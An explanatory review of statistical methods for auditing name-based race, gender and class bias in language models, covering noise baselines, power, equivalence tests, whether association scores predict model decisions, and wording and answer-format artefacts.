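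The corrected method compares the spread of six scores with the spread that six runs of an identical prompt would produce, which Morla and colleagues estimate from the noise they measured for each case. They applied both methods to 40 combinations of model, task and prompt style, some of which had overlapping data. The ratio was above 1 for 32 combinations with the original method and for 10 with the corrected one.

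They added a randomization test to check whether any group scores consistently higher or lower than the others. The test shuffles the six group labels within each case 10,000 times, each time recalculating the six group averages and recording the gap between the highest and lowest. It then calculates the p-value as in WEAT's permutation test. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, every arrangement is equally likely, so the test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. The spread within each case wouldn't work as the test statistic, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the case's highest and lowest scores.

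The main results cover 34 combinations from a study of 7,909 decisions. A ratio above 1 means the six scores are further apart than they would be from noise alone.

| Model | Combinations tested | Corrected ratio | Significant in the randomization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 15 | 0.68 to 1.02 | 0 |
| Claude Fable | 2 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 2 | 0.90 and 0.97 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.79 to 2.40 (4 usable) | 1 |

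Llama repeated itself so exactly in the other 11 combinations that there was too little noise to divide by.

Different combinations stood out on the two measures. Only two ratios, both from Llama, had confidence intervals entirely above 1, and the groups had no consistent order in those combinations (p = 0.67 and 1.00). Four combinations, all in hiring, had a statistically significant order, but their spread was no larger than noise would produce. White men's names scored lowest in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. In one, Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names.

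The short name lists weaken even this result. The randomization test can reject the null hypothesis because of a few unusual names as well as race or gender, and the white men's list has only five names, including Greg Walsh and Geoffrey Schroeder. Removing everyone called Schroeder left the direction of the result unchanged in three of the four combinations, which is mildly reassuring. Morla and colleagues accept that five names per group are too few to separate the effect of a name from the effect of a group.

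### Power

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the variation between names in the office-clerk audit is the same as before and the gap is the same in every case, the power to detect a true gap of 0.10 would be roughly as follows.

| Names per group | Responses per group | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.064 | 28% |
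| 5 | unlimited | 0.063 | 29% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 0.033 | 84% |
| 50 | 500 | 0.037 | 75% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.022 | 99% |

The second row surprises many researchers. Judd and colleagues observe that with a fixed number of stimuli, power can level off well below 100% however many participants are added, although people naturally expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power.

Morla and colleagues simulated the power of their test to detect a shift in one group's scores. With 24 cases and two runs of each prompt, the test would detect a shift of 0.8 standard deviations of run-to-run noise with 98% probability, and a shift of 0.5 with 66%. They recommend 36 cases and three runs, which raises the probability of detecting the smaller shift to 97%. Their simulation does not model differences between names, so it cannot show how many names a future audit should use.

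### Many comparisons

An audit with 34 independent tests and no real effects has an 83% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which Morla and colleagues used, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/34, the next with 2 × 0.05/34, and so on. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, along with every smaller one. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant ones to at most 5%, under suitable assumptions about how the tests depend on each other.

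The outcome still depends on which tests the researcher counts. Morla and colleagues changed their list of tests after noticing that it would count some hiring data twice. They report that four combinations survived under the new list, six would have survived under the original plan, and three survive a stricter correction.

Comparing combinations of traits further increases the number of tests, and a badly chosen baseline can then produce many false findings. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) describes datasets built from a model's real answers, with no special effect planted for any combination of traits. One method measured how far each combination exceeded what its single traits would predict, then compared that excess with shuffled data. It flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset, all of them false positives. The shuffling had also removed the effects of single traits, so ordinary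 differences looked exceptional. A baseline that kept those effects eliminated the false positives, but the corrected method still missed real interactions.

### When "not significant" supports a claim of no bias

Suppose two audits of the office-clerk decision each find a gap of 0.01, or 1 percentage point, from 5,000 responses per group. The first uses five names per group and has a 90% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.13, while the second uses 50 names per group and has an interval from −0.03 to 0.05. Neither gap is statistically significant, but the first audit's data are still compatible with a true gap of 12 points.

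An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin the researcher fixes in advance, say 5 points in either direction. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The 50-name audit passes narrowly, with an upper limit of 4.7 points, and the five-name audit fails.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, employers' callback rates differed by 3.2 points between the two groups of names, so a 5-point margin could pass a model with a larger gap than those employers had. Even if the observed gap were zero, getting the interval inside a 3.2-point margin would take about 75 names per group.

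An average effect near zero can also hide large effects on individuals. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a test of 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian names. Some surnames belonged to the legally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Surname category had no statistically significant association with scores or shortlisting, but individual scores could differ sharply. An equivalence test on the group averages would miss these differences, so researchers should also report the variation between names.

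A null result means little if the test could not have found a disparity. Researchers can check this by adding a known disparity to the data, called a planted control, and seeing whether the analysis recovers it. Morla and colleagues ran their software on a simulated model that took 25 points off every score for a Black woman's name, and the software detected the gap. This confirms that the code works, but 25 points is at least nine times the largest gap in their four significant results. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of several sizes, which also shows the size at which detection starts to fail. To support a claim that a model has no gap larger than 3 points, a researcher should plant a gap of about 3 points.

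## Studies of whether association scores predict what a model does

A developer can calculate an association score in seconds, whereas a decision audit needs many names, cases and repeated runs. The score would be a useful shortcut if models with higher scores also treated people less equally, as many researchers assumed. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version, SEAT, but knew of no research confirming that a lower score means less bias in an application.

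### How the studies work

Researchers calculate an association score for each of a set of models, measure how unequally each model treats groups in some task, such as detecting hate speech, and correlate the two sets of results. Pearson's r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear relationship and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks. A developer needs a high positive correlation to use the score as a substitute for the task. Even at r = 0.5, a straight-line prediction from the score accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the task results.

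Each model supplies one point, however many prompts it answers, so the number of models limits the precision.

| Models | Smallest r that is significant at the 5% level | 95% interval around an observed r of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | −0.83 to 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.59 to 0.79 |
| 19 | 0.46 | −0.28 to 0.60 |
| 45 | 0.29 | −0.10 to 0.47 |

These figures are reliable only if the models are independent, and often they aren't. Four sizes of GPT-2 share a design and training text, so they provide less information than four unrelated models would.

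Some researchers get more data points by making variants of one model with more or less bias. This also spreads out the scores, which makes a relationship easier to see. But this method tests whether changing an association changes behaviour, which is slightly different from testing whether the score can rank models that different companies trained separately.

### The first results

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues altered the bias in two kinds of word embeddings, word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's embedding partly from fragments of its spelling. One method was to remove sentences from the training text. Removing stereotypical sentences, such as one about a woman who is a talented housekeeper, lowers the bias, and removing sentences that contradict the stereotype raises it. The other method was to use an algorithm to push chosen pairs of words together or apart in the finished embeddings.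 After each change, they recalculated WEAT and trained a new system on the altered embeddings, for hundreds of systems in total.

The systems performed three tasks: working out which person a pronoun refers to (coreference) in English, detecting hate speech in English tweets, and detecting hate speech in Spanish. For each system, the researchers recorded the gap between groups in precision (the share of its positive answers that were right) and in recall (the share of true cases it found).

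For coreference, the correlation was moderately positive for both precision and recall with word2vec, but not significant with fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship. For recall, the correlation was moderately positive when the researchers had altered the bias by changing the finished embeddings, but moderately negative when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, they found no overall positive correlation for bias against either women or migrants.

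Even before any alteration, the choice of embedding could reverse the bias in the task. With fastText, the English hate speech detector's precision was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

The lack of correlation in this study is weak evidence about name cues, though researchers often cite the study as evidence against association scores in general. Names don't appear in the coreference test, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced the names in WEAT with general words for men and women. Only the Spanish test on migrants used names. The team took these from research on which names sound upper or lower class, reasoning that class is closely correlated with being a migrant, so the test may have measured an association with class. Names are also rare on Twitter, where people usually refer to each other by their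 handles.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, studied language models instead of fixed embeddings, using 19 released models from about six families, including BERT and GPT-2. For each measure, they calculated how much a model's scores varied across groups defined by gender, race or religion. They then correlated two association measures with four task measures: bias in detecting toxic comments, bias in detecting hate speech, and the toxicity and sentiment of text the models wrote. The 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. Thirteen were negative, and only a few were significantly positive.

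The task results were not very stable either. In a small check, Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts 100 times each. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of completions with negative sentiment from 4.6% to 15.6%. An association score can hardly predict a result that depends so much on a setting the researcher chooses.

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared association measures with the gap between men and women when a model predicts people's occupations from their biographies. Some measures correlated strongly with the gap and others much less. But the study had only five models, so even a correlation of 0.85 would not have been statistically significant.

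Delobelle and colleagues have better evidence that association scores are inconsistent. They drew 20 random sets of ten professions, scored each set's gender bias with several templates, and checked whether the templates ranked the sets similarly. Scores from two templates made of the same words, "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", were slightly negatively correlated when computed from an embedding of the whole sentence. Scores that used only the embedding of the inserted word were more consistent. If two nearly identical versions of a test rank the same sets differently, at most one of them can predict well what a model does.

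### Measuring both on the same words

A good objection to the early studies is that the association score and the task often measured different biases, and a model could easily have one without the other. For example, one standard WEAT test measures whether male words are closer to mathematics and female words to the arts, while the coreference benchmark WinoBias measures stereotypes about jobs.

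In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the work on English with matched words. For coreference, they calculated WEAT using the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias and the pronouns "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they picked words from the tweets typical of hateful or harmless messages and words typical of each group. They made 45 versions of the embeddings with different levels of bias and calculated Spearman's correlation between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines precision and recall.

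| Task and type of bias | Correlation with words from the task's data | Correlation with the standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

The objection was right about coreference, where the standard lists showed no relationship but matched words showed a strong one. For hate speech, matching the words made little difference. Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ because a coreference system has to link a job to a pronoun, which is almost what WEAT measures. A hate speech detector has to judge a whole tweet, and a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful.

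The 0.83 to 0.91 range also calls for some caution. To vary the bias, Katô and Miyao moved the job words and pronouns (and words similar to them) closer together or further apart, then used those same jobs and pronouns in both measurements. This is good evidence that the association affects the task, but weaker evidence that WEAT could identify the fairer of two unaltered models. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system's F1 was about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on sentences that contradict the stereotype, so a zero score did not mean that the system behaved fairly.

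The last row of the table is the most relevant to name-based tests, because the standard lists for race consist of white-sounding and Black-sounding names. These lists gave the large race effects in the 2017 WEAT paper, but scores from them had close to zero correlation with the racial gap in hate speech detection. That gap was between tweets that another program had classified by dialect as white-sounding or African-American-sounding. The result therefore shows that a name score does not predict how a system handles dialect, but leaves open whether it predicts how a system handles names.

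Cao and colleagues had already found that how well an association measure correlates with the text language models generate can depend on the measure's word list. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one measure with toxic and non-toxic words, keeping the models and generated text the same, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of the text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. For race, the same change reduced the correlation with the sentiment of the text from 0.67 to −0.18.

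Orgad and Belinkov (*Choose Your Lenses*, 2022) showed that how well an association score predicts what a model does also depends on the sentences used to calculate it. They studied versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that predict occupations from biographies. They measured association by how easily a separate program could extract a person's gender from the model's internal representations. In an earlier study by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, this measure was calculated on the biographies themselves and accounted for 57% of the variation in one measure of unfairness in the task (r² = 0.567). Orgad and Belinkov calculated it on WinoBias sentences for the same models and found that it accounted for only 2.5%.

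They also changed the task's test data so that every occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The unfairness measure fell from 1.94 to 0.74 when they did this by repeating biographies, but rose to 9.15 when they did it by discarding biographies. So a correlation between association and behaviour can appear or vanish because of how either one is measured, without any change to the model.

A developer can trust an association score to predict a model's behavior only after matching the score to a particular task and checking that it works there. That check requires data from the task, and a developer who has such data can usually test the task directly. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues similarly argue that finding a combination of word lists, embeddings and task in which the score is predictive may take as much work as testing the application.

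### Chilean surnames in eight models

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether association scores predict recent models' decisions about people, using surnames that suggest social class in Chile. Earlier research on more than four million residents of Santiago had found that high-status surnames cluster in particular families and neighbourhoods. The 2026 study used ten of these high-status surnames, ten common surnames and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, because high-status surnames also tend to be unusual and a model might respond to rarity alone.

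To measure association, Abdullah X asked each model to divide 100 probability points among outcomes of different status, such as more and less prestigious universities, for a person with a given surname. A second question asked about the type of secondary school. The association score was the average number of points the model gave to high-status outcomes. Unlike WEAT, this method measures associations that are explicit in the model's answers. In another version of the questions, the model could decline to guess.

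To test decisions, Abdullah X created 192 fictional profiles of people applying for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, each with four kinds of relevant evidence. The eight models scored each profile with an elite surname, a common surname and no name, while everything else stayed the same. This main decision test produced 4,608 of the study's 8,256 responses.

Abdullah X also ran an equivalence test on each model's decision gap, with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations.

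| Model | Association gap, elite minus common (points out of 100) | Decision gap, elite minus common (score points) | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Equivalent to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
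| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

Seven of the eight models, all except GPT-5.4 Nano, associated elite surnames with high status significantly more than they did common surnames. All eight did so when the comparison was with rare surnames, so rarity does not explain the result. Five models had decision gaps equivalent to zero. The two GPT models failed the equivalence test because their confidence intervals were too wide. Only Llama had a statistically significant gap, which slightly favoured elite surnames (p = 0.040).

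The margin of a tenth of a standard deviation differs in points between models because some models' scores vary more than others'. It is about 0.15 points for Llama and 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 Nano, so Llama's gap of 0.146 points would have been negligible on GPT-5.4 Nano's scale.

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association gap and the decision gap was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Comparing individual pairs of surnames within models gave 80 data points, with a correlation of 0.065. Abdullah X concludes that association was a poor predictor of decisions under these conditions, but acknowledges that the correlation across models is imprecise.

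The correlation of 0.201 across eight models is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be strongly negative or strongly positive. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of eight models would find it significant only about a quarter of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 29 models. The sign also changes with the method of calculation. The 0.201 figure uses decision gaps measured in score points. Measuring the gaps in standard deviations gives −0.19, and leaving GPT-5.4 Nano out of the original calculation gives −0.13.

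Adding models would solve only part of the problem. The eight decision gaps range from −1.4 to 0.5 points, while the confidence interval for GPT-5.4 Nano alone runs from −6.9 to 4.4. Most of the differences between models could therefore be noise, which no score can predict.

The results for individual models are much better evidence than the correlation. Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations, at 62 and 54 points, but almost no gap in their decisions. These two cases are enough to show that a model can have a strong association with a name and give it almost no weight when scoring an application, though the association might still cause harm in other tasks.

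The decision task made the surname easy to ignore. Every profile contained relevant evidence, and the main version told the models how to weight it. Abdullah X also tested a version without the weights and one with the name only in the file's metadata. Neither produced a significant difference between elite and common surnames after correction for multiple tests. In the version without weights, Mistral scored profiles with elite surnames almost one point higher, but the p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.143 after the correction. An employer who asks a model for its overall impression of a vague application might see a larger effect.

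Qwen scored profiles lower with any name than with none, by 2.7 points for an elite surname, 3.3 for a common one and 5.8 for a rare one. A name-swap pair would have missed this drop because it has no nameless profile to compare against. The gap between elite and common surnames was small because both lowered scores by about the same amount.

A model's willingness to guess someone's status also did not match the association it showed when forced to answer. GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen showed large associations when forced to answer, but always declined when allowed to. Gemini guessed for every elite surname and for none of the others. A developer who tested only whether a model declines would have rated GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini very differently, yet neither showed a detectable preference for elite surnames in its decisions.

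The equivalence results strictly apply only to the 20 elite and common surnames in the test, because the analysis allowed for variation between profiles but not between surnames. Abdullah X had also planned to repeat some runs, try an English-language context and compare two providers of the DeepSeek model, but only if spending was still below $6.75. It had reached $7.10, so the study did not include these checks.

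### Short tests against realistic writing

Tasks can also be artificial, since most people who use a chatbot never ask it to resolve a pronoun or score a fictional applicant. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) therefore compared simplified tests, which they call "trick tests", with writing tasks closer to everyday use, which they call RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects").

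Lum and colleagues studied gender and occupation more than names. One of their two simplified tests used WinoBias sentences. The other gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of fictional users of a product, and short reading exercises for people learning English. The researchers tested 40 occupations, generated 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task, and used the pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

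They applied three measures to both kinds of test: how closely the genders matched stereotypes, how far they were from an even split, and how strongly they leaned towards men overall. The seven models were three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

Among the Llama models, the middle-sized one had the least bias on all three measures in the simplified tests. Across the three writing tasks, it had the least bias in two of the nine combinations of task and measure. Picking one of the three models at random would identify the least biased model in three of the nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar.

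The writing tasks also gave inconsistent results, so a developer can't replace WinoBias with bedtime stories and assume that the result will hold for reading exercises. Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves instead of taking them from real users, and they tested only seven models from two families, which is too few to show that there is no relationship. In the version of the paper published in 2025, they conclude only that there may not yet be evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for bias in the real world.

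### When the similarity score makes the decision

In all of these studies, a trained classifier, a set of instructions or a long piece of writing comes between the association and the outcome. Some search tools have no such step. They turn a job advertisement and every résumé into embeddings, then show the employer the résumés with the highest cosine similarity to the advertisement. If adding a name to a résumé lowers that similarity, the applicant drops down the list.

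In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated a tool of this kind with three embedding models built on the language model Mistral 7B. They used 554 real résumés and 571 job advertisements in nine occupations. To each résumé they added a first name typical of Black or white men or women, followed by the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They averaged each résumé's similarity to an advertisement over ten wordings of the search instruction, selected the top 10% of résumés for each advertisement, and tested whether the groups were equally represented among those selected.

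Wilson and Caliskan measured the cosine similarity between résumés and job advertisements. A résumé-screening tool would use the same similarity to rank applicants, so their results are evidence of how it would rank them. WEAT also uses cosines, but it compares names with single words, so a model's WEAT score might be a poor guide to how it ranks résumés.

In the paper's best-known figures, the models favoured white-sounding names in 85.1% of cases and women's names in 11.1%. Each case is a statistical test for one combination of model and occupation, so the first figure does not mean that a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85% of the time. The two figures come from separate comparisons, one of race and one of gender.

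| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| White and Black names, equally frequent | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Men's and women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White and Black men's names | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White and Black women's names | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |

Wilson and Caliskan report 27 tests for each comparison. The 8.6% cannot be a share of 27, since two tests would be 7.4% and three would be 11.1%. It matches seven out of 81, so the race figures may combine the 27 tests at several cut-offs.

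The percentages also don't show how large the differences are. A test counts as favouring white names if the difference is statistically significant, whether white names make up 52% of the selected résumés or 90%. The design makes small differences easy to detect. The smallest selection was 160 résumés, which would be the top 10% of a pool in which 20 résumés each appeared under 80 different names. In such a pool, copies of the same résumé compete with each other, and a tiny change in similarity can decide which ones are selected. In a real pool, where each person appears once, differences in experience might outweigh the name for most applicants.

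The second row of the table is the strongest reason not to take the result at face value. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of web text, to match the ratio of white to Black people in the United States. When they used white names about as frequent as the Black ones, the result reversed, and the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of tests. Word frequency, which also distorts WEAT, seems to account for much of the original preference.

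The 85.1% can still matter to applicants. If white applicants tend to have more common names and the tool favours common names, Black applicants are at a disadvantage whatever the cause. Its relevance then depends on which list better resembles the names of people who apply. A population 5.5 times as large may also have more different names, so each name is not necessarily 5.5 times as common. The counts also include names used as ordinary words. "May", "Hope" and "Grant" are on the list of more frequent white names, and much of their frequency in web text comes from uses that don't refer to people.

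Even a perfectly measured ranking would cover only one stage of hiring, résumé screening, which Wilson and Caliskan place between the search for candidates and the interviews. They tested openly available models instead of a commercial product, and shortened the résumés to 1,300 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words. Outcomes for actual applicants would also depend on the software's other filters and how far down the list recruiters read.

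## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

Orgad and Belinkov found that an association score could lose almost all its power to predict a model's behaviour when they calculated it on different sentences. Tests of a model's answers have a similar weakness, because the wording of a name-swap pair can affect whether the answers differ. The wording alone cannot explain why Emily and Lakisha get different answers, since both prompts are the same apart from the name.

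A template artefact is a result caused by the form of the sentence, the format of the answer or the order of the options rather than by the name. Suppose a model says yes to Emily more often than to Lakisha when the prompt ends "Should the company offer an interview?" If the gap disappears when the prompt ends "Is an interview the right next step?", the first result is poor evidence that the model generally favours applicants with names like Emily's.

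Random variation can be mistaken for an effect of wording. Suppose a researcher tries four wordings, collects 500 responses per name group for each, and finds gaps between the groups of 6, 1, −2 and 3 percentage points. If about half the answers are yes, each gap has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The four gaps have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so chance could explain nearly all the spread. With 5,000 responses per group, the standard error would be 1 point, and the same four gaps would be good evidence that wording matters. Rewording experiments therefore need the same baseline of repeated runs as name swaps.

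### The experiments of 2022

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) manually reworded published templates for four tasks. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, altered punctuation, substituted synonyms or added words that didn't change the main content. A small group of experts in language processing reviewed the rewordings and decided by majority vote which to keep. All the tests used one model, RoBERTa base.

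| Task | Original templates | Rewordings | What filled the blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a sentence as positive or negative | 7 | 40 | Names, pronouns and phrases such as "my son" |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 1 | 3 | Gendered words |
| Detecting toxic text | 5 | 43 | Labels for demographic groups |
| Filling in a missing word | 1 | 4 | Gendered words |

The templates for rating sentences came from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. A statistical test classified each template by whether the model rated the male versions more positively, the female versions more positively, or neither. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings fell into a different category from their original. Nine lost a significant difference between male and female versions, three gained one, and one switched from favouring male versions to favouring female versions.

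Counting how many results switch between significant and not significant can exaggerate the effect of rewording, because a tiny shift can move a p-value across 0.05. The model still rated the male versions significantly higher in 28 of the 40 rewordings. A researcher who used all 40 would probably have reached the same overall conclusion as one who used the seven originals, though with less confidence.

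The missing-word task was much less stable. The original template was "[person] is [trait]", and Seshadri and colleagues recorded the share of traits that the model linked more strongly to male words than to female ones.

| Template | Positive traits linked to men | Negative traits linked to men |
|---|---|---|
| "is" (original) | 21.74% | 21.10% |
| "was" | 66.52% | 70.96% |
| "can be described as" | 6.09% | 2.74% |

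A researcher would report that the model links most good traits to men if the template used the past tense, but almost none if it used "can be described as". Both conclusions are doubtful because the last column shows that positive and negative traits moved together and never differed by more than five points. The past tense strengthened the link between male words and traits of every kind, rather than making the model's picture of men more flattering. The scoring method is meant to correct for a general preference for male or female words, but this correction also seems to depend on the template.

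In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a typical pair is "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel". The right answer is "neutral", because the doctor could be a woman. Switching to the passive voice reversed the gender gap in neutral answers, from 0.114 in one direction to 0.175 in the other.

Seshadri and colleagues accept that the rewordings "need not be semantically equivalent", and some clearly aren't. One replaces a statement about a person's feelings with one about the situation they are dealing with. Another replaces "is" with "is prone to being", which suggests that the trait is unwelcome. A model could reasonably respond to such changes, but it is harder to see why they should alter the gap between men and women.

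Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, made similar changes to two whole datasets and tested more models. One dataset, WinoGender, checks whether a model links a pronoun to a different person when "he" becomes "she". In a typical sentence, an engineer informs a client that "he" must make all future payments on time. Selvam and colleagues changed "future" to "upcoming", added an adjective, or added a clause about someone having just returned from the beach. SpanBERT seemed less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when the extra clause came after the client.

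The other dataset, BiasNLI, consists of sentence pairs like the one about the doctor and the bagel. Making the verbs negative ("did not buy") leaves "neutral" as the right answer, but it reduced one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to a version of RoBERTa. Using random tenths of the list of occupations, without changing the wording, also reordered three of the models.

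Selvam and colleagues have a convincing explanation for much of this. A weak model makes mistakes that have nothing to do with gender, such as linking "she" to whichever person is nearest in the sentence. The benchmark counts these mistakes as gender bias, and a small change in wording changes which mistakes the model makes. Newer models make far fewer of them, so we can't tell from the 2022 results alone whether newer models' scores are as sensitive to wording.

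### Answer formats in newer models

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on BBQ and on Difference-Awareness, which tests whether models recognise when it is appropriate to treat groups differently. They kept the questions the same and varied only the format. The answer options appeared in 11 ways, including letters, numbers, bullets and no list at all, and the model gave either its answer or its reasons first. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

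That gave 110 scores for each model in each question category. They then calculated how much of the variance in those scores was between formats rather than between repeated runs of one format. Even if format had no effect, about 19% of the variance (21/109) would be between formats by chance. The figures in the last column below include a standard correction for this.

| Score | Median share of variance due to format | After correction for chance |
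|---|---|---|
| BBQ, questions that supply the answer | 55% | 44% |
| BBQ, questions that lack the answer | 61% | 52% |
| Difference-Awareness, difference awareness | 90% | 88% |
| Difference-Awareness, context awareness | 85% | 81% |

These percentages compare format only with run-to-run randomness, within one model and one category, so they don't show that format matters more than bias. When a model's score hardly varies, format can account for most of a very small variation. On BBQ's race questions, for example, GPT-5.5's average score stayed within 0.021 of zero in every format, on a scale from −1 to 1. But format sometimes made a large difference, even in a leading model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on age questions that don't give enough information to answer ranged from 0.190 to 0.386 across formats.

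Tang and colleagues also report that some scores changed sign. GLM 4.7 Flash, an open model, scored 0.122 on physical appearance in one format and −0.002 in another. They describe this as a 57-fold difference, which is large mainly because the second score is almost zero. For each category, they list each model's scores furthest from zero and closest to it. These two scores have opposite signs for many of the open models but never for GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the second score is always the one closest to zero, the lists do not show how far any model leaned in the opposite direction.

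In the four categories that Tang and colleagues plotted, changing the format also often moved models between the top and bottom of the ranking. If a buyer used one of these rankings to choose the least biased model, the choice could depend on whether the answer options were marked with letters or bullets.

These results combine BBQ questions that use names with questions that don't. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) scores the two kinds separately. It uses 184 gender questions with names, such as Paul and Susan, and 176 with labels, such as man and woman. Three small open models answered them in multiple-choice, agreement-rating and free-text formats.

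Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three models in multiple choice and the least biased in free text. In multiple choice, it showed significant stereotyping with both names and labels. Gemma 12B's bias was especially strong for names when the question did not contain the answer. The other two formats produced weaker effects and smaller differences between names and labels.

The weaker effects don't necessarily mean that the models were fairer. In free text, the models more often chose no one. In the ratings, strong agreement with some stereotypes cancelled out strong disagreement with others, so the average was near zero.

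### A test based on conversations

Tang and colleagues conclude that researchers should observe how models behave in conversation instead of scoring them on quiz questions. In their method, MAC-Fairness, two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question. One copy receives an identity, such as a Black physician, and the other receives none. Both answer, see each other's answers, and answer again. When the copies disagree, the researchers record how often each one switches to the other's answer and compare these rates between identities.

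The researchers ran 8 million conversations with eight open models and emphasised effects that were significant on all three benchmarks they used. When a copy of a model played a person of a given race, age or gender, 10 of a possible 48 combinations of model and identity met that standard. In all ten, the copy kept its answer more often than a copy with no demographic identity. When a copy instead learned who its partner was, only three of a possible 48 comparisons were significant on all three benchmarks, all from GLM 4.7 Flash. That model was more likely to switch its answer for a Black partner than for a white one, and for a woman than for a man.

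Agreement across three benchmarks makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one set of questions. However, the conversations used identity labels rather than names, and they didn't include GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two copies of a model debating a quiz question is also very different from an employer screening applicants.

The method may also have the problem it was designed to solve. All the conversations used one format, with the options hidden and the reasons first. Tang and colleagues argue that any effect of the format cancels out because both sides of each comparison share it, but it cancels out only if the format affects both identities equally. Their BBQ results show that a format can change the difference between groups, so they would need to repeat the conversations in other formats to test whether the effect cancels out.

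### The order of the names

Some tests put two names in the same prompt, and this may introduce another artefact. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave models a sentence with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted better. They wrote 30 sentences and took the names from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half the pairs differed in gender and half in decade, and the order of the names was random. The abstract mentions six models, but the paper lists five small open ones, which gave 60,000 responses each, or 300,000 in total.

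In all five models, the order of the names had a larger effect than their gender, age, popularity or race. Leaving aside any effect of the names themselves, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.49 to 1 and 22.08 to 1. A model with the highest odds would pick the first name about 96% of the time.

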